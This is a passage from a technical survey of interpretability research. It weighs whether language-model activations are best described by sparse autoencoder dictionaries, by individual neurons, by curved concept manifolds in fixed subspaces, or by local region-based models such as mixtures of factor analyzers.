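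Training a bigger autoencoder to make the dictionary more complete can also make its latents less atomic. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six are more fundamental. If completeness requires a larger dictionary and atomicity requires a smaller one, there may be no size that achieves both. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective and should depend on the task.

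It is unclear what "atomic" would mean for a continuous concept, because rotating the two axes of the weekday plane together gives an equally good pair.

Templeton and colleagues trained one of the largest published autoencoders, with about 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They found latents that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. A direction that changes the model's behaviour so recognisably is more than a pattern in the autoencoder's training data.

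The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet appear to be incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Language models perform worse without the part of their activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions usually reduces a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Gao and colleagues reported a drop equivalent to about a tenfold reduction in compute for their 16-million-latent autoencoder on GPT-4. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has speculated that much of a network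 may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

These autoencoders are also weak evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Templeton and colleagues started from the hypothesis when they chose their method, and an autoencoder with a linear decoder can return only directions. If the model had a curved feature, the autoencoder would have approximated it with several directions, and many of those directions might have been easy to interpret.

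### The claim that neurons are already the basis

There is one set of directions that nobody has to train. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that takes in an activation x and adds a vector to the model's running total. Leaving aside any constant, that vector is

a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₙ(x)wₙ

where aᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron i fires and wᵢ is its fixed output vector. This has the same form as an autoencoder's decoder. It is also exact, and everyone who has the model's weights gets the same neurons. For the output of a single MLP, neurons are therefore complete and unique by construction. (They do not cover what the attention layers add.) Researchers gave up on them because they seemed impossible to interpret.

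Early results on individual neurons were discouraging. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons well, but failed for the vast majority. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, so 1,000 is about 0.3%. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

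Nick Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audit preliminary.

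A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is mostly positive, and a second factor, which can have either sign. The neuron can therefore add either wᵢ or −wᵢ, and the two can have different meanings.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity (one neuron responding to several unrelated things) to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These responses look arbitrary to anyone who sees the neuron only at the end of training.

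He gives similar explanations for famous cases in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. A neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts turns out to respond to V shapes in general. When he retrained the model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer. He thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

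Other evidence is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders splitting some of the original network's polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings, which should not help much if the neurons were clean to begin with. However, the paper covers only the early layers, and Cammarata's main complaint concerns the late ones. A network could also use superposition for only some features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

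*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition, for example if features had perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. There would then be one global basis, but it would be neither the neurons nor an overcomplete dictionary.

Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his newsletter, thezvi, that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata says his 2023 project could interpret by its most generous measure. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning.

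According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata's own text gives him some support. Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and warns in a footnote that the percentage depends on how weak activations are treated and on "what you view as 'one thing'".

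It can be hard to say whether a neuron has one role or several, because the answer can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about John the Evangelist. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap judge by output, and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with Nanda's complaint, since a neuron could add unrelated concepts on different occasions without adding two at once.

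We can avoid the argument over definitions by checking whether a description predicts what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, does this for a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations, token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

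The second test is harder, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from text on a neuron's topic. Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. The MLPs' outputs are therefore close to sparse sums of fixed vectors, much as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have one function or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

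Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does and still find it hard to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. Better descriptions of single neurons would not remove this worry, because neurons act in combination, and one that looks harmless could contribute to something harmful alongside others. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

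The neuron view has one result that an autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot match. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If this is right, some directions apply throughout the network as well as throughout one layer's activation space, which makes them global in a stronger sense than the dictionary view needs.

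However, a neuron can have a single clear function and still be local. Seven neurons that each respond to one day of the week would all count towards Cammarata's 90%, but each would cover only one part of the weekday circle. In his own experiments with InceptionV1, neurons split as the network grows, much as latents split as a dictionary grows. A small version of the network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

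*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which neurons become monosemantic because no global description of the data exists. The data fall into clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer and its own few relevant directions. A standard MLP trained on such data learns, without cluster labels, to apply the right cluster's rule to each input. Many of its neurons each specialize in one cluster, and many of these stay mostly inactive on all the others.

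## The view that concepts are curved surfaces in fixed subspaces

Olah's broad version of the linear representation hypothesis allows a feature to have a shape, as long as features still combine by addition. Some researchers go further and treat the whole shape, rather than any direction within it, as the unit of analysis. On this view, a concept such as the day of the week is represented by a curve or curved surface in a low-dimensional flat subspace that stays the same in every context. If that is right, activations have global ambient coordinates even if no single latent matches a feature.

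### A sum of points on surfaces

Bhalla and colleagues state the view as an additive mixture of manifolds. An activation is

x = sum of mᵢ over the active concepts i

where mᵢ is a point on concept i's manifold, and only a few of the many possible concepts are active at once. Each point has the form

mᵢ = bᵢ + g₁(θ)v₁ + … + gₖ(θ)vₖ

The vectors v₁ to vₖ are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the concept's subspace. The offset bᵢ is fixed, and θ is the intrinsic position on the manifold. The functions g₁ to gₖ determine the manifold's shape. For the weekday circle, k is 2 and the functions are cos θ and sin θ.

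Suppose the months form a second circle, with January at 0° and April at 90°, in a plane perpendicular to the weekday plane. A Tuesday in April is then (0.62, 0.78, 0, 1), and a Wednesday in April is (−0.22, 0.97, 0, 1). Changing the day changes only the first two numbers.

If every manifold is a ray, the sum becomes s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, so the narrow linear representation hypothesis is a special case. (The formal definition asks for manifolds of finite extent, so strictly each one would be a segment of a ray.)

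The subspaces don't have to be perpendicular. Activations in the language model Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so they can contain at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular planes. To represent more circles than that, the model would need planes that overlap slightly, which is superposition of planes instead of directions.

Older methods for finding subspaces in data assign each data point to exactly one subspace. In the additive mixture, a single activation combines points from several manifolds, as in the example of a Tuesday in April. Bhalla and colleagues chose this model because it is precise enough to define success and prove theorems, but they don't claim that neural networks satisfy it.

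### Circles for days and months

A circle can be written as a sum of two directions, so the view needs a criterion for when a shape counts as one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, would be an example of features that are never active together.

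The weekday circle passes this test. However we rotate the axes, knowing one coordinate narrows the day to at most two possibilities, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven days, so most of the data always needs both coordinates.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions. They reconstructed activations from each cluster alone and scored the resulting point clouds for irreducibility. Three clusters they had already identified by eye, for days, months and years of the 20th century, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, which are the perpendicular directions of second and third greatest variance. The first component measured intensity and set the circle's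 radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

They also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 has the circles too, but got only 8 and 10 right, no better than guessing.

For the intervention, they found a plane in which the starting day lay on a circle, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also placed Mistral's activation at many angles and distances from the centre, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

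Intervening at layer 6 of Mistral on a weekday plane found from the latents of layer 8 shifted the model's scores towards the new answer by 2.32 on average. Intervening there on a plane fitted directly to the layer 8 activations had almost no effect. The two layers seem to share a weekday plane, though the comparison covers only one concept in one model.

This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they do the arithmetic there. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than turning August halfway around the circle. It does the addition with a general mechanism whose components repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits base-10 numbers. The two results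 are compatible if the circle stores the month and the addition happens elsewhere.

### Why the curves arise

The circles may come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors approximate

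Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. For two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is to March roughly as June is to August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

A table of dot products with this symmetry has sines and cosines as its principal components. The vector for month t, measured from the average of all the months, is then

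(a₁cos 30°t, a₁sin 30°t, a₂cos 60°t, a₂sin 60°t, …)

with smaller amplitudes for the faster waves. The first two numbers trace a circle once a year. The next two go around twice and make the curve ripple out of the plane, and so on.

These ripples complicate the claim that a circle lies in a small fixed subspace. Karkada and colleagues find that M falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two months. If we apply their formula to twelve months, the plane of the first circle holds at most about 63% of the variance, however fast M falls off. Embeddings with few dimensions drop the faster waves first, which raises the plane's share. Even so, a flat circle with an embedding dimension of exactly two is a simplification, and the number of dimensions a researcher reports depends on how much variance they are willing to leave out.

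For sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models, although their proofs cover only the embeddings.

The circle of months is also robust. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a table of 25,000 Wikipedia words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, though they left May out of this plot. Other seasonal words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but number words were not. In their model of this effect, every seasonal word has its own time of year and therefore its own place on the curve, so other words can lie between two months.

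In a related explanation, Modell and colleagues (2025) proposed that the cosine similarity between activations encodes a concept's own geometry, according to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A rule for how similarity falls as two values of a concept move apart therefore determines the distance between any two points on the curve, and so the curve's shape up to rotation and reflection.

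Both explanations cover how a representation gets its shape, without requiring the model to compute with that shape. This may be why GPT-2 can represent the weekdays in a circle and still fail at weekday arithmetic.

### A curve that a model computes with

The strongest case for curved features comes from a less familiar concept, the number of characters since the last line break. Much text on the internet has a fixed line width, so a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the character count. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model reliably predicted line breaks in the right places.

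When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear function of the activations after an early layer still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985. A linear function can do this if the curve moves steadily in one direction while it twists in others, so the good fit does not show that the count is represented along a single direction.

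In one test prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten more with its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break. Gurnee and colleagues then changed only the six-dimensional part of the activations, replacing the average for the true character count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens.

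They also traced how the model uses the curve:

1. Several attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) each add a piece of the count, and the pieces sum to a curve.
2. The model keeps a similar curve for the line width. Another head rotates the two curves until a count lines up with a slightly larger width. In the head's internal space, the cosine similarity between matching points rises from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1, so the head responds when the line is almost full.
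3. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Several heads with different offsets combine to give a precise estimate.
4. The model places the remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Their sum then falls on one side of a flat boundary if the word fits and on the other if it doesn't.

The curvature matters in the second step. Two points on a circle of radius 1, at angles α and β, have dot product cos(α − β), which is greatest when the angles match. Two points on a line, at positions p and w, have dot product pw, which grows with either number and does not peak when they are equal. A head that compares quantities with dot products can therefore find a match on a circle but not on a line.

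The last step is an additive mixture, since the two concepts each have their own subspace and the model uses their sum. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a flat boundary to average activations and used it to predict line breaks in real data with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism through the latents of a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of these latents each cover a range of counts, and together they reconstruct the curve closely. The latents and the curve describe the same mechanism, and Gurnee and colleagues expect such structures in general to allow "both global parametrizations and local discrete approximations". They prefer the curve when it is available, because the latents split one rotation into many separate interactions. But they could plot the curve only after they knew which quantity to look for.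 Their early attempts without latents failed, partly because they didn't know that the model tracks the current count and the line width separately.

### What plots and interpolations can establish

Character counting is one mechanism, and reconstructing it took a great deal of work. For a wider range of concepts, the evidence is quicker to gather and easier to misread. Bhalla and colleagues examined nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For most of them, they filled a single template with different values:

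| Concept | Template | Prompts | Shape they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | "It's {time} on {day}" | 420 | Circle |
| Years | "The date is {year}" | 199 | Helix |
| Colours | "The hex code {code} is for the color" | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Temperature | "Today it's {number} degrees Fahrenheit outside" | 150 | Line |

The paper lists four of the nine shapes as lines, so the evidence for low-dimensional structure is broader than the evidence for curvature.

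They also moved activations along these shapes. For each concept, they sorted the prompts into five to ten bins and averaged the activations in each bin to get its centroid. They then moved one prompt's activation in small steps from centroid to centroid and recorded the model's predictions. As the activation moved through the temperatures, for example, probability shifted smoothly between words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The region around the centroids therefore affects the model's behaviour in an orderly way.

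There are several reasons not to infer a surface that the model uses as a whole:

- The prompts for a concept differ in little besides its value, so the main principal components are bound to reflect that value. If neighbouring values have similar activations, the plot will often be curved. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial vectors, each similar only to its neighbours on a circle, which formed a rippling curve when squeezed into five dimensions.
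- A single template can't reveal whether the subspace stays the same in other contexts.
- The steps between centroids follow straight lines, which cut across a curve, so a smooth change along them is weak evidence about the curve itself.
- The model may never produce the activations between two centroids when it reads ordinary text.

The last of these objections is the most serious for weekdays, because there is no day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. They found some support for a continuous circle in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Their irreducibility test can't distinguish seven separate points from a continuous ring, since both pass it.

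### Seven days or a continuous ring

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) directly tested whether the weekday circle is continuous, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days' average activations, moved activations along it at a steady speed, and measured how fast the model's later activations and output changed.

When they did this in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. In layer 28, close to the output, it changed much more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues think this explains why Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) found smooth changes when they moved activations along a weekday curve. This late in the model, activations map fairly directly onto the scores for each word, so a blend of two activations can give a blend of two predictions even if the blended activation has no meaning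 in earlier layers. Bhalla and colleagues worked in layer 19, between the two, so their smooth transitions could partly have the same cause.

Gupta and colleagues next tested whether the space between the days represents anything, such as the time of day. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days and found that 99.8% of the variation between times lay outside the weekday plane. Late hours did move activations towards the next day, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

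When a sentence was uncertain between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near one day's angle, rather than between the two, and moved towards the centre. Its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller when the sentence was evenly split between two days than when it definitely stated one. The days therefore behave like seven spokes on a wheel, where the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre reflects confidence.

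Seven spokes come close to the direction-only view, since each is a fixed direction with a varying strength. If they meet at the centre, they are also not strictly a manifold, because the area around the meeting point doesn't look like a line however far you zoom in.

However, other results in *Spokes, not a Ring* support the claim of fixed subspaces. Time of day has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the weekday plane, as we would expect from an additive mixture. Gupta and colleagues also took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six days. From one excerpt to another, all seven points shifted together and the circle changed size, but the points largely kept their arrangement and orientation. Subtracting the shared shift reduced the typical spread of each day's points from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius.

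This test could have revealed one weekday plane for work calendars and another for song lyrics, but it showed little sign of separate planes. The result is not conclusive, because Gupta and colleagues viewed all the excerpts in a single plane. A circle tilted out of that plane would look smaller or flattened, and they did see changes in size. The shared shift also makes the plane harder to use as a coordinate system. The axes stay the same, but the origin moves with the context, so one can't reliably read the day from the two coordinates without first working out the shift.

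The case against a continuous ring also has weak points. The sensitivity test depends on the assumption that a model responds less to small changes around activations it normally produces, and the reasons for that pattern are not well understood. Part of the stepwise response comes from the scores for the weekday names themselves, although a weaker stepwise response remains when they are excluded. More importantly, weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous ones such as colour for future work. Character counts are also discrete, but their activations may cover their curve more fully than those for weekdays do. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count after an early layer were typically off by about five characters, which suggests that the activations for neighbouring counts overlap.

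### Branches and changes of dimension

A shape can be continuous and still not be a manifold. A flag on a pole, for example, is two-dimensional in one part and one-dimensional in another, and no chart covers the place where they join. Mathematicians call such a shape stratified, meaning it is made of manifolds of different dimensions fitted together.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* that concepts have this structure. They added increasing amounts of noise to the activations of three small language models, encoded the results with sparse autoencoders, and computed the rank of a matrix built from the codes. The rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the codes vary. It changed by 57% for one model and by about 141% for the other two, and Sun and colleagues take this as proof of strata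 with different dimensions.

The inference is weak. Noise switches latents on and off, and the number of active latents affects the rank. The rank could therefore change a great deal even if the original activations lay on a smooth surface. The experiment also measures the autoencoder's codes, which can have more breaks than the activations they describe.

Sun and colleagues analysed the activations themselves in a separate step, using UMAP to compress them to 50 dimensions and then grouping them by density. Weekdays formed six to nine clusters, depending on the model, and months formed 18 to 22. The average intrinsic dimension within clusters ranged from about 2.6 to 3.8 across the concepts they tested. Separate clusters are more consistent with discrete days than with a single curve. But the prompts varied in wording as well as in concept, which could explain the extra clusters and dimensions.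 UMAP can also exaggerate gaps between groups.

The list of shapes given by Bhalla and colleagues includes a simpler counterexample. They describe the representation of geographical coordinates as a hierarchical tree. If the branches really join, the tree is not a manifold, because a fork has three arms no matter how closely you look. This is consistent with their admission that they use the word "manifold" partly out of convention and partly out of hope.

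The view could still partly hold if concepts are not curved surfaces. A tree, a set of spokes or a cluster of separate points can lie in a small fixed subspace just as a circle can, and its ambient coordinates would still be valid everywhere. But proofs that assume smooth surfaces would need new versions, and researchers could no longer safely treat the space between two known values as meaningful. The evidence so far that the subspaces stay fixed comes mostly from a few well-studied concepts.

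## The view that only local descriptions are available

The weekday plane seems to stay roughly fixed across texts, but weekdays are an unusually tidy concept. The word "National" might begin the name of a football league, a congressional committee or a register of historic places, and the directions that separate these uses have no obvious relevance to the word "catheter". On the local view, most variation in activations is of this kind. The useful directions differ between regions, so a description should first give an activation's region and then its position within it.

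Shafran and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations cluster by meaning and that activations within a cluster vary mostly along a few dimensions, while activations as a whole vary along many. These findings fit the local view but don't rule out a global one. In an additive mixture of manifolds, texts on similar topics share most of their active concepts, so we would also expect their activations to vary along only a few dimensions.

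### Tangent spaces and anchor points

The tangent space of a curved surface at a point is the flat space that touches the surface there. On the weekday circle, the tangent points north at Monday and west a quarter of the way around. The direction that measures progress around the circle is therefore different at every point.

In 2012, Bengio, Courville and Vincent interpreted sparse coding as a way of assigning local coordinates. In their interpretation, the set of active dictionary elements selects a local tangent space, and the values of those elements give a position within it. A single dictionary therefore supplies the elements for many small coordinate systems.

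Yu, Zhang and Gong turned a similar idea into a method in *Nonlinear Learning Using Local Coordinate Coding* (2009). They approximate each data point by a weighted sum of fixed anchor points, with weights that add up to 1. As Bhalla and colleagues describe it, the method penalises codes that use distant anchors. The value of a smooth function at a data point is then close to the sum of its values at the anchors, with the same weights, so a linear method can learn a curved function.

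The number of anchors needed depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, not on the dimension of the space around it. If n anchors are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and neighbours are joined with straight lines, the largest error is 1 − cos(180°/n), which is about 0.10 for 7 anchors and 0.025 for 14. An error below 0.01 requires 23 anchors, whether the circle lies in a space of 2 dimensions or 4,096. Each additional intrinsic dimension multiplies the number, so two independent circles need a grid of about 23² = 529 anchors for similar precision.

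### How a mixture of factor analyzers works

An anchor covers more of a surface if it comes with a few axes of its own. The mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s, has this structure. Shafran and colleagues apply it to language models as follows:

1. Each region k has a mean μₖ, a point in activation space that marks its centre.
2. Each region also has a small number of loadings, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. These are the directions in which activations vary within the region. The model describes an activation there as x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise, where z is a short list of local coordinates. The noise is independent in each entry of the activation and has the same variances in every region.
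3. The region is therefore a Gaussian cloud, long in the directions of its loadings and thin in all others. Its covariance is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances.
4. Each region has a mixture weight πₖ, the share of all activations that the model expects it to produce.
5. Bayes' rule then assigns an activation to regions. If pₖ(x) is the density of region k's cloud at x, the region's responsibility for x is πₖpₖ(x) divided by the sum of the same product over all regions. The responsibilities add up to 1.
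6. Within a region, the model estimates z from x − μₖ. The reconstruction is μₖ + Wₖz, averaged over regions in proportion to their responsibilities.

Training starts from k-means clusters and adjusts the means, loadings, weights and noise to make the training activations as probable as possible.

As a small example, suppose two regions on the circle have equal weights and a noise variance of 0.01 in each coordinate. The first has its centre at (1, 0) and the loading (0, 0.5), and the second has its centre at (0, 1) and the loading (0.5, 0). The activation at 30° is (0.87, 0.5). It is 0.13 from the first region's tangent line and 0.5 from the second's, so the first region gets more than 99.99% of the responsibility. The estimate of z is 0.96, and the reconstruction is (1, 0.48). The error of 0.14 arises mostly because the circle curves away from the tangent line. At 40° the first region still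 has 98% of the responsibility, and at 45° the two regions share it equally.

In practice, a local description often consists of a region's centre and an offset from it, instead of the dozens of decoder directions an autoencoder uses.

### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 100 million activations per mixture. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten loadings per region.

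Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre made words like "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. Adding one loading promoted "Register" and "Historic", another "League" and "Football", and a third "Committee" and "Congress". Other regions were broad, such as one covering genres of fiction, whose loadings separated fantasy from television series and detective stories.

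A broad concept usually spanned several regions. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. It classified 61% of the regions as sharing a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% as sharing a theme with all three.

Shafran and colleagues observed that adding a region's loadings often promoted the expected subtopic even when the activation came from outside that region. They offer this only as qualitative evidence, but it fits poorly with a strictly local view, because a direction that works outside its region is at least partly global.

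They also compared how much of each reconstruction was interpretable. They split 50 activations per method into parts and measured how much of the parts' total length came from interpretable ones. The mixture scored 0.96 and the autoencoders 0.29, but the two methods were tested differently. For autoencoders, a language model checked whether existing descriptions of the active latents were relevant to the text. For offsets within a region, student annotators checked whether an activation shared a concept with its nearest neighbours but not with the farthest points in the region. Two large parts are also easier to label sensibly than dozens of small ones. A label such as "fiction genres" can be correct and still leave out most of what the model represents about a word.

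### Finding and changing concepts

A better test is whether the regions help control a model. Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable. Researchers then replace that part with its counterpart from another prompt and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The four variables were the continent, country and language associated with a city, and the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

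For autoencoders and mixtures, a mask trained on labelled examples selected which units to swap. The comparison included principal component analysis (PCA) and two supervised methods. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) trains a mask on the activation's own entries, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace directly from labelled examples. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Variable | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
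|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
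| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the autoencoder every time, by 4 to 15 points. For this comparison, Shafran and colleagues trained smaller mixtures than the ones described above, using the benchmark's own training data. They tried 25 or 50 regions for the city variables and 100 or 250 for answer position, and reported results for the best settings. The scores for the other methods came from the benchmark's creators.

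The results also support the mixture as a tool more than they support local geometry. A single factor analyzer, which has no separate regions, matched the mixture on the city variables. It scored only about 35% on answer position, and Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables need locality. However, the single analyzer had only as many axes as one region of the mixture, at most 50. PCA, which also uses one set of axes everywhere, scored 77.9% and 74.3%, so the single analyzer may have needed more axes rather than more regions. DAS, which used a single fixed subspace, did best on answer position, at about 92%.

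The steering results make a stronger case for the importance of position. To steer towards a region, Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation x with

(1 − α)x + αμₖ

where α between 0 and 1 sets how far it moves towards the centre. For an autoencoder, they added a multiple of a decoder direction. They had the model continue the words "I think that" at 15 strengths, and a second model rated the continuations for fluency and for the presence of the intended concept. Taking the best strength for each unit, the mixtures roughly doubled the autoencoders' median score on Gemma. On Llama they raised it by about a third on average, although layer 8 was an exception. Ordinary prompting and a supervised steering method called ReFT-r1 did better than either.

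In a separate comparison on Gemma, adding a region's centre to the activation, instead of moving the activation towards it, lowered the mean score from 0.24 to 0.12. Shafran and colleagues infer that a centre works as a location, not as a direction. This is plausible, but moving towards a centre also erases part of the original activation. With α at 0.5, it removes half of whatever distinguished the original sentence. Fluency was also somewhat lower, at 0.85 to 0.90 in the later Gemma layer, compared with 1.00 for the autoencoder.

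Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that larger mixtures mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones, much as larger autoencoders do.

### Regions shared by images and text

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) extended the method to models that process images as well as text. They trained mixtures of 8,192 regions, with ten loadings each, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The training data came from captioned pictures and had equal numbers of image patches and text tokens.

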